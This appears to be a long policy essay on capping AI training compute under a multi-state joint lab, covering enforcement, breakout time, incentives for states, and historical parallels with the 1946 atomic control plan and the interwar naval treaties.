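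Developers can also divide a training run without hiding any chips. They could rent capacity from several cloud companies, each of which would see only a job below the reporting threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this compute structuring. Investigators might spot it from the amount of data that groups of chips exchange and the addresses they contact, but that would be hard unless the cloud companies shared information.

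A developer could instead split the run over time, stopping just below the cap and resuming months later under another name. MIRI's draft limits each post-training run to 10²³ FLOP, so a developer might read it as allowing ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each on the same model. Inspectors must approve each run and could refuse, but a clear rule would be safer than relying on their discretion.

The cap should apply to the total compute used to train a set of weights, regardless of who supplied the compute or when the training took place. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and sells it to another, which trains it with 6 × 10²⁴ more. The model's total is then 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds a cap of 10²⁵ even though each company stayed below it.

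To apply this rule, inspectors would need a running total of the compute used to train every large model, passed on with the weights to each new owner. Cloud companies would have to record who rented which chips, for how long and to train which model, check whether apparently separate customers belonged to the same group, and send these records to a common register. A cloud company outside the register could supply the compute that took a training run over the cap.

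## Bringing in today's leading developers and keeping states below the cap

Private developers have already passed most of the proposed caps on training compute. The largest run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times a cap of 10²⁴. The highest proposed cap, 10²⁷, would still have allowed that run. But if training compute has kept doubling every six months since then, the largest runs now use close to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above every proposed cap. States that set up a joint lab must therefore decide what to do about companies that already work above the cap.

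### Four ways to begin

Forethought proposes hiring the companies. It would also let them buy shares in the project, partly to win over the private sector. The company that won the contract might gain, since it would keep its staff while governments paid for larger training runs than it could afford alone. Its competitors would lose the right to build their next leading model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The choice of contractor could make a lead of that size permanent. States could avoid this by hiring all the leading companies. They would then have to either merge teams that now keep secrets from one another or pay for several projects above the cap, which would bring the race inside the joint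 lab.

Hausenloy and colleagues would instead have MAGIC employ its own scientists. Most people with the right experience work for the companies, so governments would have to hire them away or take over whole laboratories, including their chips and weights. The joint lab would then have no contractors running rival businesses below the cap. But the companies' owners would lose their most valuable assets unless governments bought them out. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, which made a buyout more complicated because governments would now have to compensate ordinary shareholders too. Researchers might also refuse to move. Forethought thinks some of the best American researchers would be reluctant to work for a government project, and hopes an international one would attract them more easily.

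MIRI's draft lets companies keep their existing models, so they lose nothing until they want to replace them. Newcomers could not legally train anything comparable, which would protect these companies from new competitors for a while. If methods improved tenfold a year and the cap stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP, a legal run would match a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after about 2.7 years. If states kept lowering the cap to hold capability constant, the protection would last as long as the regime did. Existing models would also reduce the joint lab's initial lead. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP is 5,000 times a cap of 10²⁴ but only ten times the largest run in Epoch AI's estimates.

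States have no real alternative to allowing models whose weights are already published. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs only on the company's servers. But nobody has a list of the people who have downloaded a published model, and an owner who deletes one copy in front of an inspector may keep another and run it outside monitored sites. An order to delete all copies would mainly take the model away from people who obey the law. The cap therefore cannot start below the capability of the best published model, which rises while states negotiate.

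A cap above the frontier would be easiest for the companies. By the estimate above, a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would leave every existing model legal and give developers about another year of growth. But the joint lab would then need 10²⁹ FLOP to train with ten times as much compute as its competitors. That would take ten million H100s about 290 days, and ten million is half the number of AI chips Epoch AI counted worldwide. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and thinks it might be politically difficult to put even that much into one project, let alone $10 trillion.

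### Politics in 2026

None of the main political steps of 2026 creates a joint lab or gives anyone an exclusive right to train above a cap. Most concern the pace of development or its safeguards. For example, employees of AI companies wrote an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which can put pressure on their employers but is not binding.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in September, is hardly more binding. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author used to negotiate national-security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. They firmly promise only to meet regularly about standards. The companies still have the same commercial reasons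 to keep advancing.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could block the training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

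A government with these powers could enforce a cap in its territory. But the rules would apply to all frontier developers alike. Amodei also calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In the meantime, Anthropic has postponed the main training phase of its next model from November to January and is trying its own 14-day waiting period.

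Diplomacy has moved more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which would meet by November. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

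In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The article also quotes an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line between the US and China. If the two governments settled those questions, the line could help a tiered regime by letting states find out sooner whether a suspicious event was a breach.

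Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent assessment of companies and public benefit. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that the plan needs both the United States and China.

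Burnham based his case partly on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That finding supports some kind of cap, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that a joint lab would know how to work safely above one.

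Some of the countries in Forethought's plan already cooperate on chips. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that on 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Five of the ten signatories are among Forethought's nine proposed founders. The Netherlands, where ASML makes its machines, did not sign. The declaration covers security of supply, not limits on training.

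Forethought published its plan in case some event suddenly changes political sentiment. It thinks governments would be more likely to create such a project if American leaders expected AI to start improving itself very fast, but that those leaders probably won't expect this.

### The time a violator needs

If states did found a joint lab, they would need to stop any member that broke the rules before it reached the forbidden capability. They can do so only if

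breakout time > detection time + response time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to get from the cap to the forbidden capability. Detection time runs from the start of the violation until other states are sure enough to act. Response time runs from then until they have stopped the work. Negotiators used the same idea for Iran's nuclear programme, as a later section describes.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and training runs become dangerous at 10²⁷. A member state expels the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s and starts a forbidden run to 10²⁷ FLOP, which takes 290 days at the speed assumed in the previous section. The inspectors report the expulsion within 10 days, and the other members need another 180 days to agree on a response and shut the site down. The shutdown comes 100 days before the run would have finished. If training methods become ten times more efficient over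 the next year, a run that reaches the same capability takes 29 days, and the same response comes more than five months too late.

Existing models can also cause the condition to fail. If the state already has a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and further training is as effective as a fresh start, it needs only the other half of the compute. The run then takes 145 days, 45 fewer than the condition requires. Letting companies keep their old models is the easiest way to win their consent, but it makes the cap harder to defend.

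The example assumes that the violation is obvious. If the state used a hidden cluster instead, detection could take much longer, because inspectors are bad at finding small sites. Members can control response time more easily than detection time. They could save most of the 180 days by agreeing beforehand on how to respond when a state expels inspectors.

They would also have to choose a response that works in time. An embargo on new chips does not stop the 100,000 already running, and sanctions that take two years to hurt do not interrupt a 290-day training run. Such measures may still deter a government that is deciding whether to cheat. Once the run is complete, the violator can copy the weights to other sites, so shutting down the original site no longer removes the model.

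### A wider gap makes leaving more attractive

The threat of punishment has to outweigh what a state could gain by leaving, which depends on how far the joint lab's models are ahead of those allowed under the cap. A large gap protects the lab's lead, because a capped developer is unlikely to match it within the rules, but it also increases what a state would gain by catching up. A government may simply fear what the lab's controllers could do with models so much better than its own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that countries have a growing security stake in the most capable systems.

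Let V be the value to a state of catching up, p its chance of success and L what it loses by leaving. In this simple model, the state leaves if pV is greater than L. With invented values of V = 50, p = 0.3 and L = 20, the expected gain is 15 and the state stays. Suppose the lab's lead then grows, raising V to 200 and halving p to 0.15. The expected gain becomes 30 and the state leaves, even though it will probably fail to catch up.

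A wider gap would keep states in the regime only if p fell faster than V rose. That might happen if a state had to match the lab by training its own model, since a wider gap would take more chips and time to close. But a wider gap does not make the lab's weights harder to steal. The gap also raises L if members share in what the lab produces, because they then have more to lose. Sharing can therefore make a wide gap more tolerable, but it also helps capped developers catch up, as any access to the lab's models does.

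### Shares, votes, chips and good standing

Forethought offers states several reasons to stay. The reward most countries would get is a share of the tenth of the project's equity reserved for those in good standing. A country of ten million people would get about 0.03 per cent of the total equity if every country qualified. If the project made $1 trillion in profit a year, that share would be worth about $300 million, or $30 a person. China would get about 0.9 per cent, or $9 billion, which is little more than $6 a person. These sums would be useful to a small state but would hardly influence a large one that expected its security to depend on the technology.

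Votes might matter more to such a state, but the founders would together hold 67 per cent of them, just above the two-thirds required for major decisions. A state that joined later and bought all the equity on offer, 23 per cent, could still lose every vote if the founders voted together. Its best chance of winning a vote would be to side with some founders against others.

Access to chips is a stronger incentive, though it works best on states that have no other supplier. Delivered chips stay useful for years, so a state could collect them as a member and then leave. An embargo would hurt it only as the chips wore out or became obsolete. By contrast, the lab could withdraw cheap access to its models within minutes, and a country whose hospitals and ministries depended on them would feel the loss that day. That dependence might keep a small country in the regime, but it might persuade a large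 one to build its own models before anyone could cut it off.

Countries in good standing may also trade in AI-related products and goods made with AI, and the lab's members promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Losing the right to trade could become the heaviest penalty in the plan, because if most goods and services came to involve AI, exclusion would amount to a general embargo. That would also hurt the countries that imposed it. A government would have to trust the promise about sovereignty because the lab's members would be far stronger, and for the same reason it could do little if they broke it.

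The United States also needs reasons to stay, because its companies could carry on alone, a stronger alternative than any other founder has. Forethought suggests that it would gain partners to share the cost, foreign researchers who might otherwise refuse to help, and first claim on scarce chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China or build a rival project. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely now, but expects them to become more plausible if governments believe that AGI is close and that being second would leave them powerless.

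### Sabotage and off-switches

When rewards and trade penalties fail, states might threaten to destroy the forbidden project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called such a system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rival states would spy on one another and sabotage any project that threatened their survival. They might start by launching cyberattacks and disrupting chip supplies, and in extreme cases fire missiles at data centres or the power plants that supply them.

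A multi-sovereign version of this idea would build the threat into the regime. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing capacity in a few secure sites and could stop dangerous work by withholding chips and models. Each member state would also have its own means of intervening, from shared off-switches to an attack in extreme cases. These means would also protect members if somebody captured the organisation.

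Sabotage would cut the response time in the breakout condition. If the other members in the example could have disabled the site within two weeks, they would have stopped even the 29-day run, with 5 days to spare. But sabotage works only against known sites, and it puts the joint lab at risk. A state outside the regime would have more reason to sabotage the lab than any other target, because the lab has the world's best models and a small number of known sites.

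Off-switches are safer than missiles, but it matters who may use them. Forethought's plan gives the founding governments switches to guard against an American takeover once the project has built AGI, since half of its data centres would be in the United States. If each of the nine governments had an independent 5 per cent chance a year of using its switch by mistake or to extract a concession, the lab would face a 37 per cent chance of at least one such shutdown each year. Requiring any two governments to act together would lower this to about 7 per cent, but would slow the response in a real emergency. Under either rule, a government planning to seize the sites on its soil would try to disable the switches first.

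### China outside the founding group

Forethought leaves China out of its proposed founding members because it presumes that the United States would refuse. It also prefers a coalition of democracies, which it thinks would be less likely to turn authoritarian and more willing to compromise and reflect on moral questions. It thinks a project under the United Nations would be more legitimate but less feasible, and could get stuck in the Security Council. Forethought concedes that a project less likely to include China could lead to a race or a conflict.

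China could still buy in later or remain outside in good standing, but the incentives are weakest in its case. Its free share of the equity would be less than 1 per cent, and only countries that had invested more than 1 per cent would have seats on the governing board. Chips would be worth more to China, but they are already in dispute. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions again and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A state that has already lost access to the best chips risks little by staying outside the regime. China would have to be offered access, but Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with it on safety without relaxing export controls. China can also retaliate by restricting its exports of rare earths and other critical minerals.

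Timing is also a problem. If China could bring together a million of the chips in the country that Epoch AI could not trace to a company, and these chips were as fast as H100s, they would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. Other states would have to notice and respond within a month. Attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed country could cause a far worse disaster than the one the attack was meant to prevent.

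China would have more reason to comply if it championed the lab alongside the United States, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. In November 2026 the public objections to global rules came mainly from Washington. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts the two leaders in Shenzhen. Trump told the summit that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi had called in the summer for more laws, monitoring and early warning, but that does not commit China to admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres, so it is weak evidence that China would accept a cap.

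If the United States and China co-founded the lab, both governments would see its most advanced work, and each would worry about what the other took from it. But if China stayed out, American companies would have to stop at the cap while their main foreign competitors kept training past it. The United States would then have a strong reason to leave the regime, and could continue alone with its chips, its researchers and half of the joint lab's data centres.

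## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

Governments have seriously considered a tiered regime once before, for atomic energy. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed most of the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries.

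*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, March 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would have had the sole right to do dangerous atomic work, while nations and companies did the rest under licence.

### Dangerous and safe work

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split in a chain reaction. One such material, uranium-235, makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, so an enrichment plant has to separate it from the rest. Another, plutonium, forms inside a reactor that contains ordinary uranium. Both routes start with uranium ore. The consultants considered an activity dangerous if it solved one of three problems: getting the ore, turning it into bomb material, or building the weapon.

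| Activity | Who could do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Authority only | No bomb is possible without uranium; thorium can yield bomb material once some uranium is available |
| Enriching uranium | Authority only | Produces bomb material |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Authority only | Produces bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Authority only | Somebody had to know which weapons were possible, but rival nations could not safely find out |
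| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Nations and companies | Cannot contribute to a bomb |
| Running small research reactors | Nations and companies, under licence | Too little fuel and power to make a weapon |
| Running power reactors on treated fuel | Nations and companies, under licence and closer supervision | Turning the fuel into bombs would take two or three years and be conspicuous |

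The Authority would approve each reactor's design and lease out the fuel. Only dangerous plants could make that fuel, and those plants also generated power, so the consultants expected about half of all atomic power to remain an international monopoly. The Authority could also eventually shut down a licensed reactor by refusing to refuel it. A joint AI lab could not stop capped developers this way unless states also let it control the supply of chips, because those developers need nothing from the lab to train their models.

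The consultants rejected a complete monopoly for much the same reason that supporters of a tiered AI regime do. In the chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they warned that its restrictions would cause resentment until the whole plan lost support. They also wanted there to be experts outside the Authority, to keep it from becoming insular. They expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move as knowledge grew, but left open which changes the Authority could make alone and which would need the consent of a UN body or of individual nations.

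### Denaturing

Power reactors could be in the licensed tier only if their fuel was unfit for bombs. The consultants proposed to denature the fuel by mixing the bomb material with another isotope of the same element, which has the same chemistry but a different atomic weight. The mixture would still run a reactor, but no ordinary chemical process could separate it. A country that wanted a bomb would therefore need a plant that sorted atoms by weight, a smaller version of the vast one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

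On 9 April, twelve days after the plan was made public, twelve Manhattan Project scientists qualified this claim in a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Two of them, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had helped write the plan. The scientists estimated that building separation plants and treating enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. A country that already had such plants would need only some months, so they thought it unwise to count on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They also said that denaturing some materials would make a bomb much less effective but would not prevent one from being made.

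Denaturing therefore lengthened breakout time, but how much depended on whether inspectors could find hidden plants. A 1972 study for the US Congress, published by GovInfo, concluded that after 25 years nobody had demonstrated the principle of denaturing in practice. That is too harsh for uranium, since most power reactors now run on fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, which cannot make a bomb without further enrichment. But denaturing largely failed for plutonium. The United States later disclosed that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

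If states had adopted the plan, the Authority might have had to take plutonium-fuelled reactors away from countries that had built them legally. The consultants asked how it could withdraw permission for a "safe" activity that turned out to be dangerous, but did not answer. States that lower an AI cap face the same problem with models that companies have already trained.

### Why inspection would not be enough

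In 1946 the consultants unanimously rejected the obvious alternative, which was to ban atomic bombs, let each country develop atomic power and send inspectors to check. A power programme and a bomb programme share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended. A single enrichment plant under national control would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Few able people would want such a job, and the host country would resent the inspectors. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

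A monopoly would make the inspectors' task much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends to do with the ore. Inspectors need only find the mine, and other countries can respond before it has produced any bomb material.

A FLOP cap on AI training lacks this advantage because it separates larger from smaller amounts of the same work, whereas the 1946 line mostly separated different kinds of work. The closest AI equivalent of a forbidden mine is an unregistered cluster of chips, which MIRI's draft prohibits above a certain size regardless of its use. The consultants' argument therefore supports controlling chips more strongly than it supports capping training runs.

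### Why the Authority had to lead research

The consultants also argued that inspectors could not find a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity, but nothing in physics required them to. If somebody invented a smaller method, the Authority had to be the first to know. (Gas centrifuges later did make enrichment plants much smaller.) The Authority would study atomic explosives for the same reason.

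Doing research would also help the authority recruit scientists. Those who would refuse to work as police might join an organisation at the forefront of their field. They could then inspect a licensed reactor while advising its operators.

This argument shows that the Authority must know as much as anyone it inspects, but not that everyone else must stop dangerous work. The consultants based that second conclusion on their claim that national rivalry in such work would defeat any inspection system. The argument also doesn't settle whether a joint AI lab could work safely above its cap. In 1946, by contrast, the United States had already been making plutonium for more than a year and knew roughly what could go wrong.

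The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, provides some evidence against the argument. According to the GovInfo study, by 1972 its staff were professional inspectors, not the researchers the consultants had imagined. Inspection is therefore possible without a leading research programme, though the agency's task was more limited than the Authority's would have been. AI inspectors would probably need more research experience, because training methods change faster than reactors.

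### Where to put the plants

In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, so other countries had to trust American intentions. The consultants wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stocks among countries. The Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it, and a UN guard would be little more than a token. But if one country seized the plants on its territory, others would still have similar plants on theirs, and everyone would recognise the seizure as a sign of war. According to the chapter on the Authority's organisation, reproduced by Atomic Archive, a country would need an estimated year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war, provided the Authority had kept dangerous stocks small.

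A joint AI lab could also divide its data centres evenly among its members. But a government that seized a data centre with the weights on it could use the model the same day, so its rivals would not have a year to prepare. Keeping a copy of the model in every member country would restore the balance but also give thieves more places to steal it from.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier trusted by Congress, to present an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946. He kept the idea of an international authority but made several changes, which the GovInfo study describes.

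First, Baruch added penalties. The consultants had wanted the plan to give other nations clear warning and enough time to act. Baruch wanted guaranteed punishment for listed violations, such as possessing a bomb, and proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

Baruch also fixed the order of the main steps. Acheson's committee had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Under Baruch's plan, it would stop making them and destroy its existing ones once the Authority was established.

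A less famous change moved the line between the tiers. Mining executives told Baruch that international ownership would be unmanageable, and one of his advisers, a mining engineer, doubted that the Authority could control every source of ore. Baruch therefore proposed giving the Authority "dominion" over uranium, a vague term that allowed nations to keep their mines under the Authority's control. This weakened the best feature of the original plan, because a national mine would no longer be a violation in itself and inspectors would have to check what happened to the ore.

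Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. A committee would work out how to ensure compliance. Gromyko also defended the veto. In July he said inspection on Baruch's terms was incompatible with national sovereignty. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the Authority interfere in a country's internal affairs.

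In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote achieved little, because no plan could work without the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build the next bomb. The commission also answered to the Security Council, where in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving its reports. The talks stopped in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test.

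### Why it failed

Part of the dispute was about the tiers themselves. Gromyko objected to foreign ownership of plants and to foreign inspectors, and those objections would have applied even if the United States had scrapped its bombs first. American mining companies also opposed international ownership, so the exclusive upper tier faced opposition in both of the countries that mattered most. Baruch partly retreated on mines, but this did not win Soviet support.

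Even a simple ban would have raised the dispute over when the United States would disarm. Baruch's timetable required the Soviet Union to accept international control while the United States still had its bombs. The consultants had assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition, which was a good reason for Moscow to refuse. Gromyko's timetable required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check that other countries were not making them. Barnard and colleagues had foreseen that the timetable might decide whether nations accepted the plan, but wrote that it would not affect whether the plan worked.

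American officials also disagreed about how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. In 1945 two of the government's scientific advisers correctly thought it could do so in three or four years, while General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, thought twenty more likely. Officials who accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to offer the Soviet Union better terms, and a government that overestimates its lead in AI could make the same mistake.

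The quarrel over penalties and the veto was another separate dispute. It is hard to tell which of these disputes was decisive, and perhaps none was. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. If they did not want an agreement, a better timetable would not have helped.

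Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. States later accepted a weaker agency and a non-proliferation treaty that left atomic plants under national control, which fits that view. But one failure at the start of the Cold War is limited evidence against monopolies in general, especially since the Soviet Union also rejected Baruch's inspections.

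### What carries over to AI

The closest parallels between the 1946 plan and a tiered AI regime are political. States would have to agree on whether American companies stop at the cap before or after inspectors enter Chinese data centres, and each government would prefer the other to go first. The public may also be less frightened than in 1946, when even fear of the bomb did not produce an agreement. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that the world had seen atomic bombs destroy cities, whereas a future technology may do no such visible harm before governments try to control it.

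The physical basis of the 1946 plan carries over to AI much less well. The consultants could build the plan around uranium because rich ore seemed to occur only under special geological conditions, but prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it. AI chips come from even fewer sources, but companies have already bought millions of them, and the same chip can do legal or forbidden work.

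The amount of material needed for a bomb also stayed roughly constant. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and weapons still need kilograms of material. If better designs had cut the requirement tenfold every year, as better methods may cut the compute needed for training, 6 grams would have been enough after three years. The small research reactors that the consultants considered safe would then have contained enough material for many bombs, and the Authority would have had to take over most of the licensed tier.

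The plan could have survived a major scientific surprise. The consultants thought people might never reproduce the sun's fusion on Earth, yet the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Because an atomic explosion is needed to trigger a hydrogen bomb, an authority that controlled uranium would have controlled the new weapon too. A cap on training compute does not offer similar protection against better methods.

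## Treaties that gave states unequal rights: navies and nuclear weapons

Two treaties show how states behave once they have accepted a lower status. The atomic authority of 1946 cannot show this because it never began work. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed some countries larger fleets than others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while every other member promises not to have any. The naval limits lapsed within fifteen years, but the NPT is still in force more than fifty years later.

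### The naval ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading into an expensive race to build battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy to stop it. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (The World and Japan, 1922) required all five to abandon their building programmes for capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It also limited aircraft carriers and the total tonnage of replacement capital ships.

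| Country | Capital ships, total tons | Share of the American total | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

Historians usually give the ratio for capital ships as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. This fits the totals on a US Navy history page, which are 500,000 tons for each of the two largest navies and 300,000 for Japan. The signed totals are slightly higher, which makes the French and Italian shares 1.67 each. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, the final allowances came from a bargain over new and half-built ships. Japan kept the battleship *Mutsu*, the United States completed two similar ships, and Britain, which had none under construction, could build two. Negotiators thus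 fitted the limit to what navies already had, and negotiators of an AI treaty might have to do the same with existing models.

The treaty counted any new warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American total because its planners thought a fleet that size could defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. It settled for 60 per cent. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw an advantage in a treaty that would also shrink the American fleet. The United States and Britain also promised not to fortify most of their Pacific islands any further. American code-breakers had read Tokyo's telegrams and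 knew that the delegation could accept 60 per cent. One of them published the story in 1931, which hurt the treaty's reputation in Japan.

### Competition just below the limit

The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. Navies that could no longer compete in battleships built cruisers as close as possible to 10,000 tons, with 8-inch guns. Most cruisers of the First World War had been about half that size. The largest cruiser allowed became the standard design, because any navy that built a smaller one risked having to fight a larger one.

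Some navies also cheated. Japan's *Myōkō* class exceeded the limit by roughly 1,000 tons, and Italy's *Zara* class by more. The treaty provided for no inspectors. The British discovered that one Italian cruiser, *Gorizia*, was overweight when it came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

The treaty set generous limits on aircraft carriers and let the United States and Japan convert unfinished capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. Two Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, by which time carriers were replacing battleships as the most important warships. The negotiators had put their strictest limits on the weapon that mattered most in 1922. States that cap training compute could make the same mistake if inference or post-training turns out to matter more.

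The United States, Britain and Japan failed to agree on cruiser limits at Geneva in 1927 but reached a treaty in London in 1930. Part III of the treaty limited the three countries' cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to a copy at the National Library of New Zealand. Japan got about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in cruisers with 8-inch guns, 70 per cent in lighter cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. All five countries also postponed building new battleships until the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

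Negotiators closed the gap for cruisers eight years after the Washington treaty, and designers began to work around the new limits. Japan's *Mogami* class carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest allowed on a light cruiser, and Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons, well below their real weight. Their designers had planned the mountings so that the navy could later fit larger guns, which it did in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired. A developer could similarly train a model below the cap and design it to be upgraded past the cap later.

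France and Italy stayed outside Part III, partly because France would not accept equality with Italy. The treaty included an escalator clause, mainly to reassure Britain. If a party believed that an outsider's shipbuilding threatened its security, it could exceed its limits after notifying the other two parties, which could then raise their own limits in proportion.

Britain, France and the United States again used escalator clauses in a further London treaty of 1936, after Japan had walked out of the talks. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty failed to join. It rose the next year. In 1938, when Japan refused to say what it was building, the three raised the tonnage limit to 45,000. Escalator clauses preserved the agreement among the remaining states but loosened its limits whenever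 another state stayed out. An AI regime with such a clause would raise its cap just as an outsider's training runs were making the world more dangerous.

### Why Japan left

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, and under the Washington treaty's rules this ended the treaty for everyone two years later. Until the treaty expired, Japan kept to its total for battleships but not to the weight limit for cruisers. Its navy had asked for designs of a much larger battleship a few months before the notice. Shipyards began the first, *Yamato*, in 1937 and finished it in December 1941. It weighed about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The other powers had seven years between the notice and the first forbidden ship. Under an AI cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, by the earlier calculation, a state with 100,000 H100s could exceed the cap in about three days.

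The United States and Britain, the upper tier, had largely kept their promises. They scrapped ships and built no new fortifications on the islands named in the treaty. Until 1934, when Congress authorised a navy of full treaty size, the United States did not build all the ships it was allowed, so Japan's real disadvantage was smaller than the treaty ratio.

There is still a good case for blaming the ratio. Many Japanese officers had opposed it from the start, and better terms in 1930 did not satisfy them. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted those terms. Japan demanded equality in the final talks and left when the other powers refused.

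Yet Japan had been bound by the same ratio for twelve years, and the larger change in that time was in its foreign policy. It invaded Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933. Its government expected the United States to oppose its expansion in Asia, so a fleet able to defend home waters was no longer enough. France and Italy had identical allowances for capital ships, but only France signed the treaty of 1936. Italy, angry at the sanctions over its invasion of Ethiopia, did not join until 1938.

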